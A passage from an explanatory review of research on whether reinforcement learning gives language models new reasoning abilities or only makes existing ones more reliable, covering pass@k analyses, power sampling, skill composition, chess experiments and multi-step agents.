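where T is the number of tokens in the response. A perplexity of 1 means that the model would have predicted every token with certainty. Responses from the RL model had low perplexity under the base model, similar to the least surprising of the base model's own responses. This is suggestive, but the test used only two AIME problems with 16 responses each. Perplexity is also an average per token. A 500-token response with a perplexity of 1.2 has a total probability below 10⁻³⁹, and a few decisive, unlikely steps can disappear in such an average.

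The comparison with distillation is more persuasive. Distillation is SFT on text written by a stronger model, in this case DeepSeek-R1. The distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed well above its base model at every k, but the RL version did not. Pass@k can therefore detect when training widens a model's range of abilities, and here supervised training widened it.

Yue and colleagues suggest that RL struggles to do the same because the number of possible responses is enormous. A model can explore them only because earlier training steers it towards sensible text, but that steering also keeps it close to familiar solutions. Sampling 32 attempts per question during training instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly. Making the trained model's output as random as the base model's recovered only some of the lost performance. Yue and colleagues also suggest that repeated interaction with an environment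 might reduce this limitation, which Zhai and colleagues tested with their search agents.

The gain in reliability still matters, because a correct answer among 256 attempts is useful only if someone can identify it, and many agents get only one attempt.

### Whether the extra solutions are lucky

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Picking numbers at random would give a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models don't guess uniformly, but luck is a serious concern with that many attempts.

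Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether correct answers came from sound reasoning or luck. On the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved at all, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the RL model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning. Of the hardest remaining problems, the base model had a sound solution for 5 of the 6 with a clear verdict, and the RL model for 4 of 6. There is no sign in these very small samples that the base model succeeded mostly by luck.

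Wen, Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (June 2025). They replaced pass@k with CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. There were too many solutions for people to read, so they had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model check each one several times. They reported results under three rules, which required at least one, most or all of the checks to approve.

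A comparison of Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B first reproduced the crossing curves under ordinary pass@k. Under CoT-Pass@K, the RL model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. Its lead was larger on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on MATH500 and AMC 2023 because the base model soon found sound solutions too, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

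Wen and colleagues also prove a theorem about why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Suppose a share p of attempts reason soundly, sound reasoning gives the right answer with probability a, and flawed reasoning gives it with probability b. With large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

sound: (1 − p)(a − b) / σ,

flawed: −p(a − b) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is 20%, a is 90% and b is 10%, sound attempts average +1.46 and flawed ones −0.36. Training then favours sound reasoning, although the reward depends only on the answer.

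The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that a is greater than b. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail when a model has a flawed way of reasoning that happens to produce right answers. The theorem also assumes that the model already makes some sound attempts for training to reinforce. It therefore describes rising reliability, which is compatible with the view it was meant to answer, that reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable. The case for new abilities therefore rests on the AIME curves.

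Those curves weaken the original result. For at least one pair of models on two short-answer tests, much of the base model's apparent catching up comes from flawed solutions. But each AIME set has only 30 problems, and the judge makes mistakes. With up to 1,024 attempts, a single wrongly approved solution can make a problem count as solved, which is why the strictest rule matters. A judge trained for long reasoning might also be biased towards the more explicit style of an RL model, and repeated checks wouldn't remove that bias.

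Luck is unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by chance. Even for programming, the findings vary between training runs. Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, another RL-trained model, whose developers reported better pass@k up to 1,024 attempts and a persistent lead on a recent programming benchmark.

RL also doesn't eliminate flawed reasoning. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still had errors in the reasoning.

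### Longer training and selected problems

Another reply is that the RL runs were too short and too narrow. *ProRL* (2025) argues that earlier experiments covered single subjects and stopped before real exploration could begin, and it reports a much longer run. Wen and colleagues describe its results as mixed, with new reasoning patterns but also some loss in pass@k. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, cite it as evidence that prolonged RL can beat base models even with many attempts. Length alone can't explain this, since pass@256 fell steadily with more training in the run tabulated above, and the variety of tasks may matter more.

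Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to address questions on which every attempt fails. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem, then picked ten problems it had solved only after dozens of attempts and ten it had not solved but that seemed nearly within reach. A stronger model wrote solutions to these 20, and they trained the first model on those solutions with SFT. They then trained it with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems matched to its level. They repeated this cycle three times with each of five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

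Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, the base versions left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. The new versions solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base versions had solved, which left 350 unsolved.

RL is hard to credit for this because the stronger model's solutions entered the student through SFT, and the main comparison doesn't include a model trained on those solutions without RL afterwards. The experiment shows that a little supervised training combined with RL can extend the set of problems a model solves, but not whether RL turned what the model learned from those solutions into a general skill or only made it reliable.

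The baselines are also strangely low. In this experiment DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved 0% of AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and 16.7% within 256 attempts, even though Wen and colleagues used the same model to judge solutions to AIME problems. Something in the set-up, perhaps a length limit or the answer format, seems to have lowered its scores. If training fixed such a problem, the model would appear to have gained a new ability.

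Four of the papers in this debate report the single-attempt accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 as 17.7%, 34.5%, 39.0% and 49.8%. As in the 13-parameter experiments, part of any gain after RL may come from the prompt or answer format.

### Sharpening a model without training it

If RL only concentrates probability on responses the model already favours, then a better way of choosing among those responses should produce similar gains. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with what they call the power distribution. The idea is to raise the probability of every complete response to a power α, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

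p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α.

Suppose a model has just three possible responses to a question, and α is 4, the value that Karan and Du used:

| Response | Original probability | Fourth power | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.0625 | 86.6% |
| B | 30% | 0.0081 | 11.2% |
| C | 20% | 0.0016 | 2.2% |

If A is correct, accuracy rises from 50% to 87% without any training or information about the answer. If only C is correct, accuracy falls from 20% to 2%, and the chance of producing C at least once in eight attempts falls from 83% to 16%.

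On a test with one question of each kind, sharpening raises the average pass@1 from 35% to 44% and lowers the average pass@8 from 91% to 58%, which is enough to reproduce the crossing curves.

Developers can already sharpen a model's output with less compute by lowering the temperature, which raises the next-token probabilities to a power at each step. This differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole answers, because a likely first step can lead to poor continuations. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a toy model that must work out 2 + 2. The model starts by planning 40% of the time and by guessing 60% of the time. Planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time, and guessing 55% of the time.

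Lowering the temperature to the equivalent of α = 4 makes the model guess 83.5% of the time, because guessing is the more likely first step. The power distribution instead sharpens the probabilities of whole responses. The most likely response is "plan, then answer 4", and the power distribution raises its probability from 0.4 × 0.95 = 38% to 55%. Overall accuracy rises from 71% to about 74% with low temperature and to 86% with the power distribution.

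A real model has too many possible responses to list, so Karan and Du approximate the power distribution by repeated revision. Their sampler writes part of a response, picks a random earlier point, rewrites everything after it, and compares the two versions. It tends to keep the version that is more probable under the model, after correcting for how likely the sampler was to produce each version from the other. After ten rounds, it extends the response by another block of 192 tokens. On MATH500, this method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

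They compared the sampler with models trained by GRPO on the MATH training problems. These are the single-attempt scores on MATH500:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 49.6% | 40.0% |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 69.0% | 47.8% |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 74.8% | 50.8% |
| GRPO | 74.0% | 78.5% | 40.6% |

For the Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of RL. Low temperature alone, which requires no extra computation, recovered more than half of RL's gain. The Phi results are weak evidence about RL in general, because GRPO hardly improved that model. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, power sampling beat GRPO for all three models, but the GRPO training used only maths.

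Power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO. On MATH500 it did better than GRPO whenever the models had more than one attempt, and with many attempts it matched the base model.

In January 2026, Ji and colleagues replaced the repeated revisions with short trial continuations, which estimate how good the rest of the answer is likely to be after each candidate step. This was up to about ten times faster. In the slowest case, the time per problem fell from 2.5 minutes to 0.22. Accuracy on MATH500 was about the same as before, at 70.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 75.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, still slightly behind GRPO. On a DeepSeek maths model that had already been through RL, the method added only one point (49.2% to 50.2%), as one would expect if RL had already done most of the sharpening.

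### How far the power distribution explains reinforcement learning

The samplers work, but possibly for some reason other than approximating the power distribution. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, October 2026) argues that with realistic amounts of computing they never get close to that distribution. The revision method accepts nearly any change that makes a response more probable, then gets stuck. Another version, Power-SMC, develops 64 responses in parallel, but those left at the end come from only six distinct beginnings.

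A much simpler method did about as well as Power-SMC. It generates 16 responses in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. With the Qwen2.5-7B base model, it scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling.

Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution directly, so that any remaining weakness would come from the target. The trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 75.4% and 35.1% for low temperature. Phi-3.5-mini gained only two points on MATH500 and scored below Power-SMC. The Qwen2.5-7B base model collapsed into responses that were much too short.

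The collapse happens because each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than 1. Short responses therefore tend to have higher probability, and raising the probabilities to the fourth power exaggerates the difference. RL on reasoning tasks often makes responses longer, so the power distribution is a doubtful model of what RL does. The collapse doesn't undermine the practical finding that much of the gain is available from the base model's own likely responses.

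Tomihari and Sato work out exactly how power sampling and RL are related. When RL includes a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy is

π*(y) ∝ π(y) · exp( r(y) / β ),

where π is the starting model and r is the reward. If the reward is the model's own log-probability for the response, this becomes the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. Power sampling therefore aims at the same result as RL in which the model's confidence takes the place of a correctness check.

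Verifiable rewards for correct answers can make an unlikely correct response likely, as long as it appears during training. Rewarding confidence alone can't do this. Suppose C is the only correct answer among the same three responses, and β = 1/3, which corresponds to α = 4. A reward of 1 for C multiplies its weight by e³, or about 20, and raises its probability from 20% to 83%, whereas the power distribution lowered it to 2%. Under either formula, a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

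Making a model more confident improves its accuracy only when its more likely responses tend to be correct. Tomihari and Sato prove that, as the power-sampling exponent α increases, accuracy on a question changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log-probability. In a network with random weights, where the two are unrelated, power sampling produced more probable responses, but accuracy stayed at zero.

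They also used SFT to train the sharpening into the weights. They collected power samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 problems and trained the same model on them, without checking any answers. Accuracy on MATH500 under ordinary sampling rose from 50.8% to 64.3%. At low temperature, the trained model scored 72.2%, compared with 68.3% for the original. At least in this setting, a large improvement in reliability required neither RL nor a verifier.

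### Rewards unrelated to correctness

The same reasoning may help explain some odd results. According to a summary by Talwar and colleagues, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) found that maths scores can improve even when the reward has little correlation with correctness, or a negative one. Talwar and colleagues also cite work from the same year in which RL on a single training example recovered most of the usual gain.

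Gains from random rewards may be specific to Qwen models. The contrast that Clay and colleagues found between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo 3 partly supports this. Random rewards are therefore more useful as a control, to check how much of a gain depends on correct answers, than as a substitute for real rewards.

The other objection is contamination: the model's original training data may have included the test problems, perhaps with their solutions. A contaminated model may give a remembered solution high probability, in which case any kind of sharpening will make the model output it more often. Wen and colleagues say they can't tell whether Qwen2.5-32B finds MATH500 easy or has seen the problems before, because its training data is not public. Tomihari and Sato can't fully rule out contamination either. This problem affects the power-sampling results more than most, since they rely heavily on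 Qwen models and MATH500. It also makes the AIME 2025 comparison more informative than its 30 problems would suggest.

### Models that solve open problems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models of about 4 to 32 billion parameters working on problems with known answers. Larger systems have since produced results that would have been hard to predict from these experiments. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes OpenAI's AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard optimization problems. Nobody had found a proof before, so the system can't have copied it from its training data.

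The proof still doesn't show which stage of training supplied the ability. The system may have succeeded because of general training on text, demonstrations, RL, or a very large number of attempts with a reliable way of checking them. To find out what RL contributed, researchers would need to test the model from just before RL on the same conjecture, with the same tools and number of attempts.

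## How reinforcement learning changes reasoning strategy

Pass@k measures whether a model reaches the right answer in at least one of k attempts, but not how it gets there. A model could change its whole approach during training without becoming able to solve any new problems.

Suppose the film agent sometimes looks up the director and sometimes answers from memory. RL might train it to search when its memory is unreliable, which is selecting among strategies it already has. RL might also train it to write better search queries, which is executing an existing strategy better. Or RL might lead it to form a new strategy, such as listing a country's directors and checking their films. These changes are hard to tell apart in ordinary models because nobody knows everything the models saw in pretraining, the general training on text that comes first. Most of the evidence therefore comes from artificial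 tasks, where researchers control what the model has already learned.

### Choosing between two known methods

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, arithmetic problems that use only the numbers 0 to 10. Any larger result is replaced by its remainder after division by 11, so 28 becomes 6. Each problem also replaces the numbers with arbitrary labels, such as "e8" for 3, and supplies the key. The relabelling makes it harder for the model to rely on arithmetic it learned in pretraining.

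The problems come in two types, evaluation and inversion. With the labels removed, an evaluation problem might be "Start with 7, multiply by 4, add 3, and give the result." An inversion problem hides the starting number, as in "Multiply x by 4, add 3, and the result is 9. What is x?"

The forward method takes the steps in the order given. On the evaluation problem this is easy, since 7 × 4 = 28, which becomes 6, and 6 + 3 = 9. On the inversion problem the model has to write 4x + 3 = 9 and solve for x, which gives x = 7.

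The backward method undoes the steps, starting with the last. This makes the inversion problem the easier one. The model subtracts 3 from 9 to get 6, then undoes the multiplication by 4. In this arithmetic that means multiplying by 3, because 4 × 3 = 12, which becomes 1. The result is 18, which becomes 7. On the evaluation problem, the model must call the unknown result y, work back to 3(y − 3) = 7, and solve for y = 9. Both methods are valid for both types of problem, but each is awkward for one of them.

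Krishnamurthy and colleagues used SFT to teach one version of the model only the forward method, another only the backward method, and a third both, with the method for each example chosen at random. The examples had two to five steps, and all three versions reached about 80% on new problems of that length. Then came GRPO on problems with six to nine steps, with a reward for the final answer alone. These are the single-attempt scores on the longer problems:

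| Methods taught | Stage | Evaluation | Inversion | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | After SFT | 97.1% | 10.7% | 57.0% |
| Forward | After RL | 99.3% | 11.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward | After SFT | 11.9% | 38.9% | 24.5% |
| Backward | After RL | 11.6% | 96.0% | 50.8% |
| Both | After SFT | 64.3% | 27.1% | 47.0% |
| Both | After RL | 97.1% | 94.1% | 95.7% |

The model that could use both methods learned within about 40 training steps to use the forward method for evaluation and the backward method for inversion. The models that could use only one method did not improve on problems that method didn't suit. The forward-only model never learned the backward method, which would have raised its score on inversion problems from 11% to over 90%.

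This is good evidence that no new method appeared in these runs, but weaker evidence that RL can't produce one. After 20 passes over forward solutions, the model may rarely have written a backward one for GRPO to reinforce. The runs were also short, at 500 to 1,000 steps, and included a KL penalty.

### When execution improves

RL raised the backward-only model's accuracy on inversion problems from 39% to 96%. The model had no other method to choose, so it must have become better at carrying out the one it had. Its accuracy improved only when the RL problems were longer than the SFT examples. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead ran RL on problems with two to five steps, the same model's accuracy on long inversion problems fell to 26%.

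The two effects can be seen separately in the model that knew both methods. After RL on short problems, it scored 92% on long evaluation problems but only 32% on long inversion problems. It had apparently learned which method to use but couldn't keep the backward method going for six or more steps.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues credit selection with most of the improvement. We can check this roughly from the table. If the model with both methods had always picked the right one, but executed it only as well as the single-method models did after SFT, it would have scored about 70%. If it had kept choosing at random, but executed each method as well as the RL-trained single-method models, it would have scored about 55%. It actually rose from 47% to 96%, a gain much larger than the sum of the two separate gains. Executing the backward method well helps a model little if it picks that method half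 the time for the wrong problems.

Selection can also look like a general preference for one kind of reasoning. When 90% of the RL problems were evaluation problems, about 90% of the model's solutions came to use the forward method. The model was matching methods to problems, but someone who counted only the methods might have concluded that RL favours forward reasoning.

### Chess moves before and after training

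Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied chess, which is more complex than arithmetic with two ready-made methods. A chess position may offer dozens of moves, and a chess program can judge each one. The researchers built their models from scratch, at sizes from 5 million to 1 billion parameters.

Training had three stages. The models first learned to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, with no English text. SFT then taught them to reason before moving in a chess puzzle. To make these examples, the researchers sampled several continuations of the game from a pretrained model, merged those that began with the same moves into a tree, and wrote the tree out branch by branch, followed by the correct line. Finally, GRPO trained the models on puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise.

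Shen and colleagues then tested the sharpening idea that Karan and Du had applied to language models. If RL sharpens move probabilities uniformly, a single power α should turn the probabilities after SFT into those after RL in every position. In a 50-million-parameter model after 750 steps of RL, the best-fitting α was 1.35, so RL did sharpen the probabilities on average. But sharpening by that amount removed only 17% of the measured difference between the SFT and RL policies. When the researchers fitted α to each position separately, only half of the values lay between 1.14 and 2.81.

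The poor fit rules out uniform sharpening of moves, but it doesn't quite rule out uniform sharpening of whole responses, which Karan and Du's method aims at. A move's probability is the total probability of all the reasoning that could lead to it. Sharpening whole responses can change these totals unevenly, much as in the 2 + 2 example, where it made planning overtake guessing.

To see what had happened in individual positions, the researchers tracked whether the correct move was among the model's three most likely ones. They highlight three patterns:

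- The correct move was already in the top three and became more likely. This was the main pattern on easy puzzles.
- The correct move had a probability below 5% and rose into the top three. This became more common on hard puzzles.
- The correct move stayed outside the top three, while the wrong move that the model had originally preferred became more likely. This also became more common on hard puzzles.

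In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move. SFT spread the probability over many candidates but left the correct move with little, and RL then made the correct move the most likely. Another wrong move kept a sizeable share of the probability throughout. The mistakes that RL reinforced help explain why it raised single-attempt scores much more than scores over 16 attempts, which barely changed in the larger models.

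The rarer a correct move originally was, the more striking it is. A move just under the 5% threshold would come up about once in 20 attempts, and making it the most likely move is still a gain in reliability, as Yue and colleagues use the term.

### Broader search, but not deeper

Because the chess models write their reasoning as moves, Shen and colleagues could turn each attempt back into a tree and measure it. In models with 20 and 50 million parameters, RL produced trees with more branches but about the same or slightly lower maximum depth. The candidate moves and the predicted opponent replies both got better, according to the chess engine Stockfish. The models also became more likely to consider the correct move and to play the best of the moves they had considered.

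Looking further ahead improved much less. After 1,000 steps of RL, few of the larger model's attempts contained the full solution to puzzles four moves deep. A reward that depends only on the result gives some reward for trying another first move, since that move can succeed straight away. Following one line further is rewarded only if the model also gets every later move right. This may be why breadth improved first, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

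### What pretraining contributes

The chess models also allowed a comparison that would be very expensive with ordinary language models, between spending computing power on pretraining and spending it on RL. Across 36 combinations, Shen and colleagues fitted the formula

score = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref),

where L is the pretraining loss (how badly the model predicts held-out human games), N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C is the computing power spent on RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term gives the score at the reference amount, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL.

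Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL (r = 0.84). According to the fitted formula, the best share of the total budget to use for RL rises from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. The formula is a local approximation, since scores can't rise forever. It was least accurate when predicting results for the largest model size from the smaller ones, with a typical error of about five percentage points. The main pattern also appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model that the researchers trained on maths texts.

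The models that predicted human play better before RL also gained more from it, so RL doesn't make up for weak pretraining, at least at these sizes.

### Combining known skills into new ones

The strongest case for new strategies comes from experiments on composition, in which a model has to chain skills it learned separately. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that transform text, with meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the text, so applying them in that order turns "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then "saehit".

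Yuan and colleagues first taught the model each function separately, through SFT on its own correct solutions. They then ran RL on problems that combined two functions, and tested the model on functions that were not used in RL. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on three-function problems, and from about 1% to 15% on four-function problems. RL on single functions produced almost no improvement on these longer problems.

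The alternative to RL was a closely related method, repeated SFT on the model's own correct answers to the same two-function problems. It reached 15% on new two-function problems, where RL reached 64%, and never got past 2.6% on three-function problems.

The mistakes changed too. Before RL on combined functions, over half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored the combination entirely, and over a third misunderstood its structure. Afterwards, none ignored it. In 55% of its answers, the model handled the structure correctly but made a mistake in one of the individual functions. (Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the sorting.)

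Some of this carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. RL on the text functions alone raised a model's score on three-number puzzles from 17% to 35% if the model had already learned the basics of Countdown. A model with the same RL but no Countdown basics failed completely, which suggests that what RL taught worked only with skills the model already had. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) applied RL to Countdown itself and found that models could solve puzzles with more numbers and with solution structures they had not seen in training. The models mastered balanced solutions, which divide the work between two smaller calculations, before solutions that are one long chain.

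### Shortcuts the starting model never wrote

The model in the text-function experiment may have seen plenty of function composition during a large pretraining run that nobody outside Meta can inspect. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on strings of symbols and a fixed set of rewriting rules. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", applying both turns "bae" into "bc" and then into "a".

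The model's task was to reduce a long string to a given symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model could finish only by skipping steps, for example by rewriting "bae" directly as "a". Pretraining contained no such shortcuts. On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the pretrained model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts per problem, while the RL-trained model solved some of them within 16 attempts.

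The reward didn't check whether the steps were valid, so RL could have taught the model to use invalid ones. The researchers checked every step against the rules and found that RL increasingly produced valid shortcuts, which the model reused in other problems. SFT on the model's own successes also produced shortcuts, but most were invalid.

The group comparison in GRPO explains this difference. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and four failures. SFT on the successes trains the model to imitate everything in them, including the shortcut. GRPO weights the shortcut by +1.73 in the success and by −0.58 in each of the four failures. The total is about −0.58, so the shortcut becomes less likely.

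Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a real language model, which had to simplify logical circuits whose operations had made-up names. After SFT on single steps, it rarely solved problems that required shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. It also correctly used a shortcut that the RL problems had never required in seven of nine test circuits.

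This goes beyond choosing among complete solutions the model already produced. But the result depends heavily on the length limit. With a higher limit, the starting model could presumably have solved many of these problems one step at a time. RL taught it to compress a known procedure, which is a real change in strategy but perhaps not a new kind of reasoning.

### Why some models learn to combine skills and others don't

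*OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on separate maths skills and found that they usually failed at problems that required combining those skills. Yuan and colleagues argue that this training contained no combined problems, so it did not reward the models for learning to combine skills.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues did run RL on combined problems, so that reply doesn't cover their work. In a variant of their arithmetic task, the answer to one problem fed into the next. RL greatly improved accuracy on chains of three to five parts if the SFT examples had included some two-part chains. If the examples had included none, RL brought no improvement, although the model could solve each part on its own.

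Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile these results. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit. All three did each operation almost perfectly. Some versions also saw 100 or 300 examples that combined the two. Qu then gave every version the same RL on combined problems, with these single-attempt scores before and after:

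| Combined examples before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Even Gemma, which learned to combine the operations without any examples, had some success before RL began. Qu found that it had solved 6 out of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, which was apparently enough. The model of Yuan and colleagues had much more to build on, since it already solved about 5% of three-function problems before RL.

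Besides knowing the parts, then, the model must sometimes put them together by itself. Clay and colleagues found the same dependence on early successes with their movie quote, but here the first successes can be on easy combinations, and the skill can then spread to harder ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) found this on real maths problems with larger models. After RL on problems joined in pairs, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78% on problems joined in threes, compared with 58% after RL on ordinary problems.

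### Backtracking and the timing of reasoning steps

Developers who say a model has learned to reason often point to habits such as stopping to check a result. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) defines four of these habits: backtracking (dropping an approach after spotting an error), verification (checking an intermediate result), setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the desired result). According to Qu's summary of that work, models that lacked these habits improved less under the same RL, and first training them on text rich in such reasoning made RL considerably more effective.

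An increase in backtracking after RL is therefore weak evidence of a new ability. The model may have backtracked occasionally before RL, and RL may have selected for backtracking on the problems where it helps, as with the forward and backward methods.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They used nine pairs of models with up to 32 billion parameters, each pair made up of a base model and a reasoning model built from it. They sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 categories according to the network's internal activity. For each category, they then found a steering vector, a set of numbers that nudges the base model towards that kind of step when added to its internal activity.

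In the combined system, the base model generated the text while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's internal activity determined which steering vector to apply. For the four pairs in which the reasoning model was trained with RL, the combined system closed about 76% of the gap in maths scores between the base model and the reasoning model, with steering on only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. For the four pairs in which the reasoning model was trained with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's output, the system closed about 11% of the gap.

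The timing and the choice of vector both mattered. Applying a vector from a random category cut recovery to between 20% and 28% in the two pairs tested. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while SFT on another model's reasoning teaches it new steps.

The first half of that conclusion fits the arithmetic experiment well, but the evidence is less clear-cut than the title suggests. The researchers trained the steering vectors to make the base model predict the RL model's next token, so the vectors may contain some of what RL added as well as what the base model already had. The 76% is also an average, and recovery was only between 49% and 60% for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models on the two harder maths tests. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for SFT could reflect a failure to find good vectors.

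### What counts as a new strategy

Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that RL could take a model from two-part to five-part chains. They call this improving an existing strategy because they reserve novelty for patterns that were missing from the earlier training. Yuan and colleagues found nearly the same thing when RL on two-function problems helped a model solve four-function problems. They call this a new skill because they count any systematic combination of old abilities that solves previously unsolvable problems. Venhoff and colleagues look at individual steps, so under their approach a new arrangement of familiar steps counts as better timing.

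Two groups describe RL as reaching beyond the starting model's preferences, but they use very different thresholds. Shen and colleagues treat a chess move as rare if its probability is below 5%. Abdulsalam and colleagues point to problems with no success in 1,024 attempts, which suggests probabilities at least fifty times smaller.

Studies disagree on whether RL extends composition to longer combinations. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, studied models of up to 32 billion parameters that write programs to solve visual puzzles. They found that a few SFT examples that can't be solved by a shortcut were enough to teach composition, and that RL preserved this ability but didn't extend it to longer combinations. RL did extend it in the experiments with text functions, arithmetic chains and joined maths problems. The difference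 may come from the task, or from how often the models managed longer programs before RL started. Qu's measurement, which counts successes on the RL problems before training begins, would be an easy way to find out.

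## What changes when the agent can act over many steps

A maths problem gives a model all the information it needs at the start, but an agent has to find some of what it needs as it goes. Its early steps therefore determine what information the later ones can use. If the film agent never looks up the film, it can write the second query only by guessing the director's name, and further attempts help only if one of them includes a correct guess. The length of the tasks and this dependence between steps are both reasons to suspect that RL might do more for agents than for models that answer in one go.

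### How small gains compound

Suppose a task takes n steps, every step has to go right, and the agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability pⁿ. Over 20 steps, an agent that is 95% reliable per step succeeds 36% of the time, while one that is 99% reliable succeeds 82% of the time. Longer tasks widen the gap:

| Steps | 95% per step: one attempt | 95% per step: within 64 attempts | 99% per step: one attempt | 99% per step: within 64 attempts |
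|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | nearly 100% | 82% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 32% | 37% | nearly 100% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 0.2% | 13% | nearly 100% |

At 20 steps, both agents have the same pass@64, which correctly suggests that they differ only in reliability. At 200 steps, the same improvement per step takes an agent from almost never succeeding in 64 attempts to almost always succeeding. This would look like a new ability when measured by pass@64, although the agent could already do each step 95% of the time. On long tasks, the distinction between ability and reliability therefore depends partly on the number of steps.

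Real agents don't follow this formula exactly. An agent can recover from a bad search by trying another query, and a single misunderstanding can spoil every later step.

### Limiting both attempts and searches

Zhai and colleagues defined PASS@(k, T) to separate the benefit of trying again from the benefit of searching further. It is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use the search tool at most T times. They estimate it with the pass@k formula, counting only attempts that succeed within that limit as successes. When T = 0, the agent can't search, and the measure is the same as ordinary pass@k.

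They applied it to the prompted, SFT and RL versions of their search agent, all built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The test had 100 problems of each of three types. The agent had no tool for the maths problems, and neither training method had covered maths. Comparison questions needed two facts that the agent could look up in either order. In bridge questions, like the film question, the second search depends on the first. For each search question, the tool chose from ten paragraphs, two with the necessary facts and eight distractors, and returned the one that best matched the keywords in the query.

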